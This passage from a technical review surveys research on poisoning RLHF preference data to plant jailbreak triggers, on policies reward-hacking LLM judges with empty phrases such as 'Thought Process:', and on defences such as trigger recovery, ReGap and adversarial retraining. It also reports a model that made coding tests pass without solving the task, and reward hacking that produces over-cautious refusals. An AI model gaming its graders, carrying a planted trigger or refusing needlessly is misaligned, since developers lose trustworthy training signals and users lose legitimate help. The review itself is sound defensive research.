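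The attack's effect on safety didn't match its effect on the reward model's accuracy. On "How" questions, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 71% to 60%, but the policy's share of harmful answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.6%. On other questions, the reward model was as accurate as before, but harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate reward model doesn't reliably produce a safer policy. The trigger changed answer length far more than safety, but the attack still increased harmful answers overall.

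A variant without a trigger is closer to the case where the policy writes the adversarial text itself. Wang and colleagues swapped 5% of the preference labels to favour responses with more exclamation marks. After RL, the frequency of exclamation marks in responses (presumably the share with at least one) was 76.3%, compared with 1.7% for the clean policy. RL had spread a feature that the reward model overrated, as it would spread a universal prefix. However, the policy already used exclamation marks occasionally, so it didn't have to discover them, and they don't favour unsafe content.

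### How much poison newer models need

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence asking for an honest answer. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect on the policy after PPO, even when 5% of the data was poisoned. The attack worked on the larger models when the researchers also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples (about 90 of 4,500) in the earlier supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes its detailed comparison of poison levels to the smallest Qwen model, but elsewhere it says that model entirely resisted the PPO attack, so it is unclear which model produced those figures.

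This casts doubt on Rando and Tramèr's statement that the attack works without poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. They included the data at that stage for simplicity, but the newer experiments suggest that the policy needs it. A policy that always refuses gives the poisoned reward model no harmful answers to reinforce, so the policy must first learn to comply when it sees the trigger. Poisoned fine-tuning isn't enough on its own, because PPO with a clean reward model brought the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered harmful requests with which the policy complied) back to almost zero. A clean round of DPO before PPO also suppressed the planted behaviour so well that the poisoned reward model couldn't restore it.

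The two papers also disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning alone can plant a universal trigger. Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data didn't produce a trigger that worked on unseen prompts, and they credited RL with making the trigger universal. The newer experiments show that RL isn't necessary, since poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave a success rate above 90% on held-out harmful questions before any preference training.

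DPO is easier to poison than PPO because it trains the policy directly on the harmful responses in the data. With clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. When 0.5% of the refusal examples were also poisoned, poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs was enough for 100%. These attacks poisoned randomly chosen pairs. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. It also cites work in which swapping only 0.3% of the labels, carefully selected, was enough to manipulate models.

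*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoning. The effect of an attack had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, and some attacks also worked with triggers that were absent from that data. *GREAT* (2025) aims to produce this kind of generalisation in RLHF. A developer who finds and blocks one trigger may therefore leave others working.

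The difficulty of poisoning a large dataset depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data. If the 2,100 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's successful attack were enough for a dataset of any size, an attacker would need to poison only 0.008% of the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2. If the attacker needed 5%, that would be 1.3 million pairs, which no single annotator could supply.

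The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. This took about 250 poisoned documents at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

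Souly and colleagues did not test preference data, and there are reasons to doubt that their result carries over to RL. A reward model might well learn a trigger from a fixed number of poisoned pairs, since it learns from labelled examples as in supervised fine-tuning. But the policy also has to encounter the trigger often enough during RL to explore harmful answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them. Training reward models and policies on datasets of different sizes, each with the same 2,000 poisoned pairs, would help settle the question.

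An attacker also needs the developer to use the data. In a DPO experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured responses with a negative stance towards AI. The poisoned data still improved the model's benchmark score, so a developer who selects data by benchmark results might keep it. Switching to rule-based rewards doesn't remove the threat. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a jailbreak trigger in a model trained by RL with verifiable rewards.

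### A competition to recover the triggers

Developers can't always keep poisoned preference data out, but they might still find the trigger afterwards. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find such triggers. The organisers used poisoned RLHF to train five chatbots from Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the data so that every trigger would have a strong effect.

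For each chatbot, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. They had the chatbots' weights, the training questions and a clean reward model that measured how safe each answer was. The string couldn't contain instructions or make the chatbot give the same harmful answer every time.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table gives the average safety score on 2,300 private test questions for the two best teams, TML and Krystof Mitka. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

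| Chatbot | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Mitka recovered the fourth trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly, and the fifth except for its final exclamation mark. Both top entries relied on comparing the five chatbots. Training had changed the internal vectors for the trigger's tokens by an unusual amount, so tokens whose vectors differed most between one chatbot and the others were likely to belong to its trigger. For four of the chatbots, this cut TML's candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Developers rarely have several otherwise identical models with different triggers, so this comparison would usually be impossible, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge.

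The chatbots also responded to strings that nobody had planted. On the fourth chatbot, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. TML found this string with a gradient-guided search for text that made the chatbot's standard refusal less likely. On the first chatbot, seven teams each submitted a different string that lowered the average score below −4. None of these was the planted trigger, which lowered the score much further, to −12.

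These other strings may work because they are ordinary jailbreaks, of the kind a search can find in many unpoisoned chatbots. Or the poisoning may have taught the chatbots a broader rule, such as complying whenever a question ends in strange text. Random strings lowered the safety scores by 0.2 to 3.3 points on the organisers' validation questions, which somewhat supports the second explanation. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr found that "SUDO" had no effect on an unpoisoned model. Running the same searches on an unpoisoned chatbot would distinguish between the two explanations, but the competition didn't include one.

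These strings act on the policy. The contestants never saw the poisoned reward models, so the results don't show whether the same strings would also reverse those models' rankings.

### Measuring the reversal from the policy alone

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, looked for a sign of the reversal that doesn't require access to the reward model. They recover a reward from a fine-tuned model $\pi$ and the model it started from, using the same reversed formula as Christian and colleagues. For a safe response $y^+$ and a harmful response $y^-$ to the same prompt, their measure, ReGap, is

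$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

This is the recovered reward of the safe response minus that of the harmful one, divided by $\beta$. A negative value means that fine-tuning has favoured the harmful response, which Xie and colleagues call reward misspecification.

On the competition's five chatbots, ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no added text, about 40% with a trigger planted in one of the other chatbots, and nearly 99% with the chatbot's own trigger. ReGap therefore clearly separates the real trigger from the others. The increase from 20% to 40% is another sign that these chatbots are sensitive to strange text in general. One chatbot had rates above 50% with some of the other chatbots' triggers.

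The 99% figure probably overstates how well ReGap would work in practice. Xie and colleagues generated each harmful response by giving the poisoned chatbot its own trigger, so the chatbot was bound to assign that response a high probability when they added the trigger again. A developer looking for an unknown trigger would have to use harmful responses from another source. ReGap also only tests candidate triggers, so the developer would still have to search for them.

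## Observed training runs: what policies find on their own

In ordinary RL, the policy has to find text that the reward model scores too highly on its own, whereas in the poisoning experiments an attacker planted the trigger. Policies trained against LLM judges have found such text, and in one run the policy replaced almost every answer with a two-word phrase. Policies trained against learned scorers of text and images have mostly developed broader habits of content and style.

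### A run that collapsed onto two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem while training a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and output yes or no for a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

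Afterwards, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Most of its other answers were a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The verifier marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

The phrase is a universal input because the same text fooled the verifier on most prompts, and the policy found it through ordinary RL. Unlike the policies in TOMPA, which wrote gibberish, this policy wrote plain English and was trained with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). But the verifier was an LLM judge, not a scalar reward model. The phrase also replaced the answer instead of raising the score of a bad one, so the run provides no evidence about unsafe content.

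The phrase was probably easy to find. The policy generated four responses to each question, or 120,000 in total, so a response with a starting probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 12 times even without reinforcement. Models often begin solutions with such openers, so the policy mainly had to learn to stop there. The penalty was also small: at this $\beta$, even the one-in-a-million prefix from the earlier calculation would lose only about 0.14 points, while an accepted answer earned a full point. This comparison is rough because the run rescaled its rewards.

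### Ten empty answers and twelve judges

Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers on five benchmarks to see how common the weakness was. The answers were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives false positive rates, the share of questions on which a judge accepted the empty answer. The first four columns of figures are averages over the ten answers, and the last is the highest rate for any one answer on any benchmark. GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic, and AIME contains competition problems from 1983 to 2024.

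| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | AIME | All five benchmarks | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
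| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Some proprietary models did well on particular benchmarks. OpenAI o1 accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers on mixed subjects and on AIME, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1% on mixed subjects. But o1 accepted the step-by-step sentence on 37.3% of GSM8K questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of questions from MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates don't describe current frontier models.

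A policy gains more from an empty answer when it can rarely answer correctly. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B before RL. It solved 88.2% of GSM8K problems but only 0.3% of those from AIME 2024. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the empty answer "Thought process:" earned a reward on 90.9% of GSM8K questions, hardly more than honest answers would, and on 82.3% of AIME questions. The two AIME figures cover different sets of years, but the difference is so large that a policy must have far more to gain from cheating on hard questions.

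Blocking known phrases wouldn't help much, because phrases with similar meanings can also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to their English phrases, then tried a few on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." succeeded on 50.0% of GSM8K questions.

### Model size, reasoning, voting and the question

Larger judges weren't consistently safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest false positive rate, but it was a poor judge, agreeing with GPT-4o barely more often than chance would predict. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer.

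Removing the question from the judge's prompt makes that mistake harder, and it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. A judge may also need the question to tell whether two open-ended answers are equivalent.

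In another test, judges reasoned before each verdict, and the majority verdict of five attempts was used. This reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but increased Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama 3 8B improved on MATH, where its rate fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

Majority voting over a judge's attempts helps only if most attempts are right. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five accepts it about 16% of the time. At 70%, the majority accepts it about 84% of the time. On most prompts, a universal input makes the judge wrong more often than right.

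### Repair with 20,000 truncated answers

To train more robust verifiers, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 responses with yes-or-no labels. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences usually restate the task, so the researchers labelled them all wrong. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to make Master-RM. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added data.

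Master-RM almost never accepted the empty answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human judges about as well as GPT-4o did. The truncated answers in its training data account for only part of this resistance to empty answers. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Adding the truncated answers reduced the average to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

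The test used fixed phrases, and the researchers report no new RL run against Master-RM. A policy in training could still find different phrases, including some placed at the end of a wrong solution, a case the truncated answers don't cover.

### Verifiers in mathematical training

Huang and colleagues compared verifiers by training a Qwen2.5-7B policy against them on mathematics problems. A rule-based verifier, which compares answers with hand-written code, was more than 99% precise, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. Its main fault was rejecting about 14% of correct answers, mostly because they were in an unexpected form.

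To recover those answers, the researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck every response that the rules rejected. With an ordinary DeepSeek model as the checker, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to be a better verifier. On a fixed test set, it accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

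It was a worse training signal, though. After about 450 iterations, the policy's reward surged. GPT-4o re-marked responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, but its marks did not show a matching improvement and later fell steeply. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or long stretches of gibberish. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, little better than with rules alone. Reward hacking also occurred on another mathematics dataset and on science questions.

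Huang and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of exploit on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted near-empty symbols in 29.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the model it started from, but it accepted less gibberish (10.6% instead of 20.8%). Both were vulnerable, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. They suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same kind of policy did exploit the fine-tuned version. One string may work almost every time even when the average rate for its kind of exploit is low, and whether the policy samples that string early enough depends on chance.

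Huang and colleagues also changed the prompt for their fine-tuned verifiers to include the original question. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question makes a judge easier to fool, so the new prompt may account for some of the vulnerability that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning.

The verifier's output format seems to matter too. xVerify, a fine-tuned model that gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the main kinds of exploit, and in a full training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Multi-sub RM also answers directly and did well, while General-Verifier, which reasons first, was vulnerable in both studies. But a direct verdict is not enough, because the untuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama models also answered with only yes or no and accepted most of the empty answers.

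### Over-cautious answers

Policies trained against scalar reward models tend to fail less abruptly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists three typical results of reward hacking: stylistic imitation without substance, excessive redundancy, and over-caution, in which the policy may refuse or hedge when it should answer.

A polite refusal fits almost any prompt, so it could be a universal input if a reward model overrated it. Several of the reward models in the HARVE audit showed signs of this bias. A policy that exploited it would become less useful, not more harmful. Whether reward hacking leads to unsafe content therefore depends on which errors the reward model makes.

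Miao and colleagues also propose a way to detect hacking during training. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector $h$, and its training objective penalises information in $h$ that doesn't help predict preferences. For responses from the model before RL, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors. They then measure how unusual a new response is by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

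$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

This measures distance in units of the normal variation in each direction. If the original vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ has a known distribution, and the method can flag any response whose $D^2$ falls in the top 1% of it. The share of flagged responses should start near 1% and rise as hacking spreads. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked consistently appeared as outliers.

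This could catch a strange prefix as it became common. It would be less likely to catch a stock phrase that the model often used before RL, because responses containing that phrase would lie near $\mu$. It would also flag good answers that are unusual.

### Image generators with access to gradients

Image generation is a harder test of learned reward models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Because pictures are continuous, a developer can calculate the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the generator's weights and use it to adjust them directly. A language policy in ordinary RL doesn't get gradients from its reward model.

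In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues used this method to raise scores from a model that rates pictures for beauty. The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. In another experiment, a generator tuned on just 45 animal prompts applied its learned style to other subjects. Behavior that raises scores on a few prompts can therefore carry over to many others.

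The habits a policy learns depend on the reward model. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among three reward models trained on human preferences between pictures, HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that gradient-based tuning on ImageReward produced excessive detail and high-frequency noise.

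These artefacts resemble universal perturbations in that similar changes raise scores across many prompts. Many image reward models turn the picture and the prompt into vectors and score how well the two match:

$$r = f_{\text{img}}\cdot f_{\text{txt}}$$

If a colour shift adds a vector $v$ to $f_{\text{img}}$, the score rises by $v\cdot f_{\text{txt}}$. When the $f_{\text{txt}}$ vectors for different prompts share a component, a shift along that component raises the score on all of those prompts, much as one perturbation raises every score from a linear scorer.

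The main difference is that a tuned generator can redraw the whole picture, with no limit on the size of its changes, so its artefacts are usually visible. But both phenomena can come from the same kind of search. Clark and colleagues also tuned a generator so that a classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

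Shen and colleagues try to cancel the shared bias by scoring each image twice, once with a desirable phrase added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one. The reward is the difference between the two scores. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two prompt vectors, the colour shift adds only $v\cdot(C_1-C_2)$ to the reward, which is zero when the shift raises both scores equally. They tuned FLUX, an open image generator, with this method (SRPO) and three others, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts.

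| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The three older methods, ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO, raised the reward model's score, but people rated fewer of their images excellent overall. SRPO left the score unchanged, and people rated its images far higher. DanceGRPO uses RL without gradients from the reward model, so this failure can occur without gradient access. SRPO's developers ran the comparison and reimplemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV for it, so the size of SRPO's lead needs independent confirmation.

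### Errors that image reward models share

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found opposite biases in two reward models. HPSv2 favoured bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted ones. Training on HPSv2 made one generator's images garish but improved another's, which had been plain, so whether a bias does harm depends partly on the generator. The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), reports that averaging the choices of several reward models makes training more resistant to reward hacking, as one would expect when their biases cancel.

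Averaging reward models can't remove errors they share. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with RL against three rewards: HPS (which predicts human preferences), Grounding DINO (which checks for the requested objects) and ORM (which judges whether a picture matches its prompt). Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training on either of the others produced simpler scenes. But training on any of the three, or on HPS and Grounding DINO combined, also produced duplicated limbs, distorted objects and bodies merged with other things.

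The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with one flawed image in each pair, and scored them with several reward models.

| Scorer | Prefers sound image | Equal scores | Prefers flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
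| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Hong and colleagues' figures suggest that the rewards used in training failed to penalise broken anatomy but did not encourage it. Grounding DINO and ORM gave equal scores to most pairs of sound and flawed images, and HPS ranked the pairs at close to chance. Structural errors could therefore grow while the generator raised its reward in other ways. Hong and colleagues describe the generator as exploiting a shared loophole, which is a stronger claim. These errors also differ from adversarial inputs, which raise the score. Only Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the flawed image the higher score more often than the sound one, and neither was a training reward in these runs.

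Collapse onto a single image doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong. Clark and colleagues write that reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards, while *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it is unavoidable when training maximises expected reward. The later paper is right about the loss of diversity. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, even if every score is correct. But if that image is ugly or doesn't match the prompt, the scores must contain errors.

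Reward hacking persists with newer reward models and narrower forms of training. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), a policy controls only an image generator's sampling settings. Trained with HPSv3 as the reward, it learned to ignore small but important details in prompts. Its win rate rose when HPSv3 was the judge but fell when Gemini was. In one example, HPSv3 scored a colour picture higher although the prompt asked for black and white. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images during tuning, and that stopping early reduced the damage. *PAST* (2026) still calls reward hacking in these generators unresolved.

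### What developers disclose

There is much less evidence from commercial training. A limited search of developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 found no account of a fixed phrase fooling a learned grader in a production run. The closest case was a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery, which it partly blamed on an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery works on many prompts, but it is a general habit rather than a fixed text, and the signal may have accurately measured what users liked in the moment.

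Developers also use "reward hacking" for exploits that don't involve a learned reward model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that learned during training to make coding tests pass without solving the task. The model exploited flaws in the tests, which a better reward model wouldn't fix, so this is not evidence about universal inputs.

Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial reward model, its training prompts, the strength of the KL penalty or the samples from early in a run. They also don't see abandoned runs. A developer would notice a policy that answered every question with "Thought Process:" and would never release it, so the lack of such models on the market doesn't show that these collapses are rare.

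A stock phrase that adds half a point to the reward of otherwise normal answers would be more likely to survive into a released model. Outsiders could count how often the model writes the phrase, but it might have come from the fine-tuning demonstrations rather than from RL. To tell which, they would need the phrase's frequency before and after RL, and the reward model's scores for the same answers with and without it.

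## Retraining experiments: reward models trained on adversarial data

A developer who catches a policy exploiting its reward model can add the exploit to the preference data, label it as the worse answer and retrain the reward model. A similar fix worked for verifiers, which almost stopped accepting empty answers after training on truncated solutions. For scalar reward models, researchers have tried adding better ordinary data, mismatched answers and adversarial answers. Each helps, but the gains are largest on the kind of text they added, and there are almost no results for unsafe answers under attack.

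### Twenty-six million ordinary pairs

If reward models are exploitable because preference data cover too few kinds of text, more data might fix the problem. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models.

The researchers selected the pairs in two stages. The first built up about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators, who could use search engines and other tools, labelled a trusted "gold" set. In each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on this set and searched the unlabelled pool for similar pairs. They retrieved eight for every gold pair the model got wrong and one to four for every pair it got right. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using human-labelled pairs as examples.

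The second stage used no new human labels. Pairs could go into the training data without further checks if the reward model's preference matched their original label, and language models evaluated the rest. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, also filtered the pairs.

The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a one-round test, filtering by human annotators raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone.

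The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Zhang and colleagues fooled this same model with gibberish in at least 97.6% of their tests. The curation process probably couldn't have prevented this, because it searches for the reward model's mistakes, as an attacker would, but only among answers already in public datasets. The second stage may also preserve mistakes that the reward model shares with the original labels, such as a preference for length, because it doesn't recheck every pair on which they agree. Benchmarks built from ordinary answers don't reveal either problem.

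### Answers to a different prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) addresses another gap in preference data. Both answers in a pair nearly always respond to the prompt, so a reward model can do well without using the prompt. If the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one in 80% of pairs, always picking the longer one gives 80% accuracy. The researchers call a feature an artefact if it depends only on the answers and not on how they relate to the prompt. Examples include length, bold type, stock openings and a universal prefix.

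To make artefacts less useful for predicting preferences, they mix in answers from other prompts. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and the four answers to two other prompts, then label the possible pairs as follows:

1. Between the prompt's own two answers, the original label stands.
2. An answer to this prompt beats an answer to another prompt, even if annotators had rejected it.
3. Two answers to other prompts tie.

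This creates 14 new pairs for each original one. Most are too easy to teach the model much. When Bukharin and colleagues tried answers from other prompts as an attack on a reward model, none succeeded. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding the 700,000 original pairs gave 2.4 million, which they used to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one alone.

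The new model, RRM, was much less biased towards length. When each model chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, RRM's choices averaged 1,770 characters and the ordinary reward model's averaged 2,992. RRM's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.8% against GPT-4, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary model's. On RewardBench, RRM's average accuracy was 84.2%, up from 80.6%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

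### A prefix planted in a tenth of the data

In one RRM experiment, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data and none of the rejected ones. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on this data. Then they sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a chatbot, added the prefix to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and used each reward model to select the best answer. The RRM selected answers with the prefix less often than the ordinary model did.

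Selection can amplify a prefix greatly. If the prefix added more to the score than any difference in content, choosing the best of 64 answers would raise its share from 5% to

$$1-0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

The shuffled pairs remove most of the reason to learn such a bonus. In the altered data, whenever exactly one answer in a pair has the prefix, that answer is chosen. In the new pairs that match an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, the prefix appears equally often on the chosen and rejected answers. Across all the pairs before filtering, an answer with the prefix beats one without it about 53% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

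This works only for prefixes that already appear in the data. Shuffling can't balance a string that no answer contains, so RRM has no obvious defence against a string found by gradient search. RRM is better suited to the stock phrases that a policy is likely to produce early in training.

The second labelling rule could also cause problems with unsafe requests. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable, but a rejected answer to a harmful request may be a set of dangerous instructions. Under their rule, those instructions would rank above a general refusal taken from another prompt. Such pairs must have been rare or had little influence, since accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. A developer whose data contain many refusals might need an exception to the rule.

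### A thousand adversarial answers

Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model on answers from their attack, Adv-RM. They kept an answer only if the disagreement between the attack's two reward models was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level. In their synthetic experiment, this filter raised the attack's success rate from 73% to 93% under the strict criterion. Almost all the remaining answers were bad, so the researchers could label them as rejected without human checks. For the chosen side of each pair, they used an ordinary answer with an above-average score.

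The researchers added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The paper tests the effect on RL by training 8-billion-parameter policies against the different reward models and having LLM judges compare them with the original chatbot. The policy trained against the retrained reward model stayed better than the original for two to three times as many training steps as the policy trained against an ordinary reward model. RRM also did well, but training against it was less stable.

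In the synthetic experiment, retraining mostly prevented the later decline in the gold score but raised its peak only slightly. A developer with a trustworthy way to measure quality could therefore skip retraining, stop the run at its peak, and lose little. Retraining is more valuable to a developer who can't tell when the decline begins.

Two rounds of adversarial training also triple the GPU time. An ordinary reward model took about 32 GPU hours to train and the policy took 192, for a total of 224. Each adversarial round adds another 224 hours because it needs a new attacking policy and a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

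Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attack's answers are too similar to one another and that the reward model overfits to them. This is consistent with their attacks on leading reward models, which exposed one characteristic flaw in each model, so a thousand examples may represent only a few distinct errors.

The claim that the attack stopped working warrants caution for the same reason. An image classifier retrained on ten universal perturbations was still vulnerable to a newly computed one. Adv-RM's test is stronger than a test on old examples because the attacker searches again after each round. But the attacker always uses the same search method, which is unlikely to find text like TOMPA's gibberish. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on TOMPA's examples to future work.

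### A penalty for edits that raise the score

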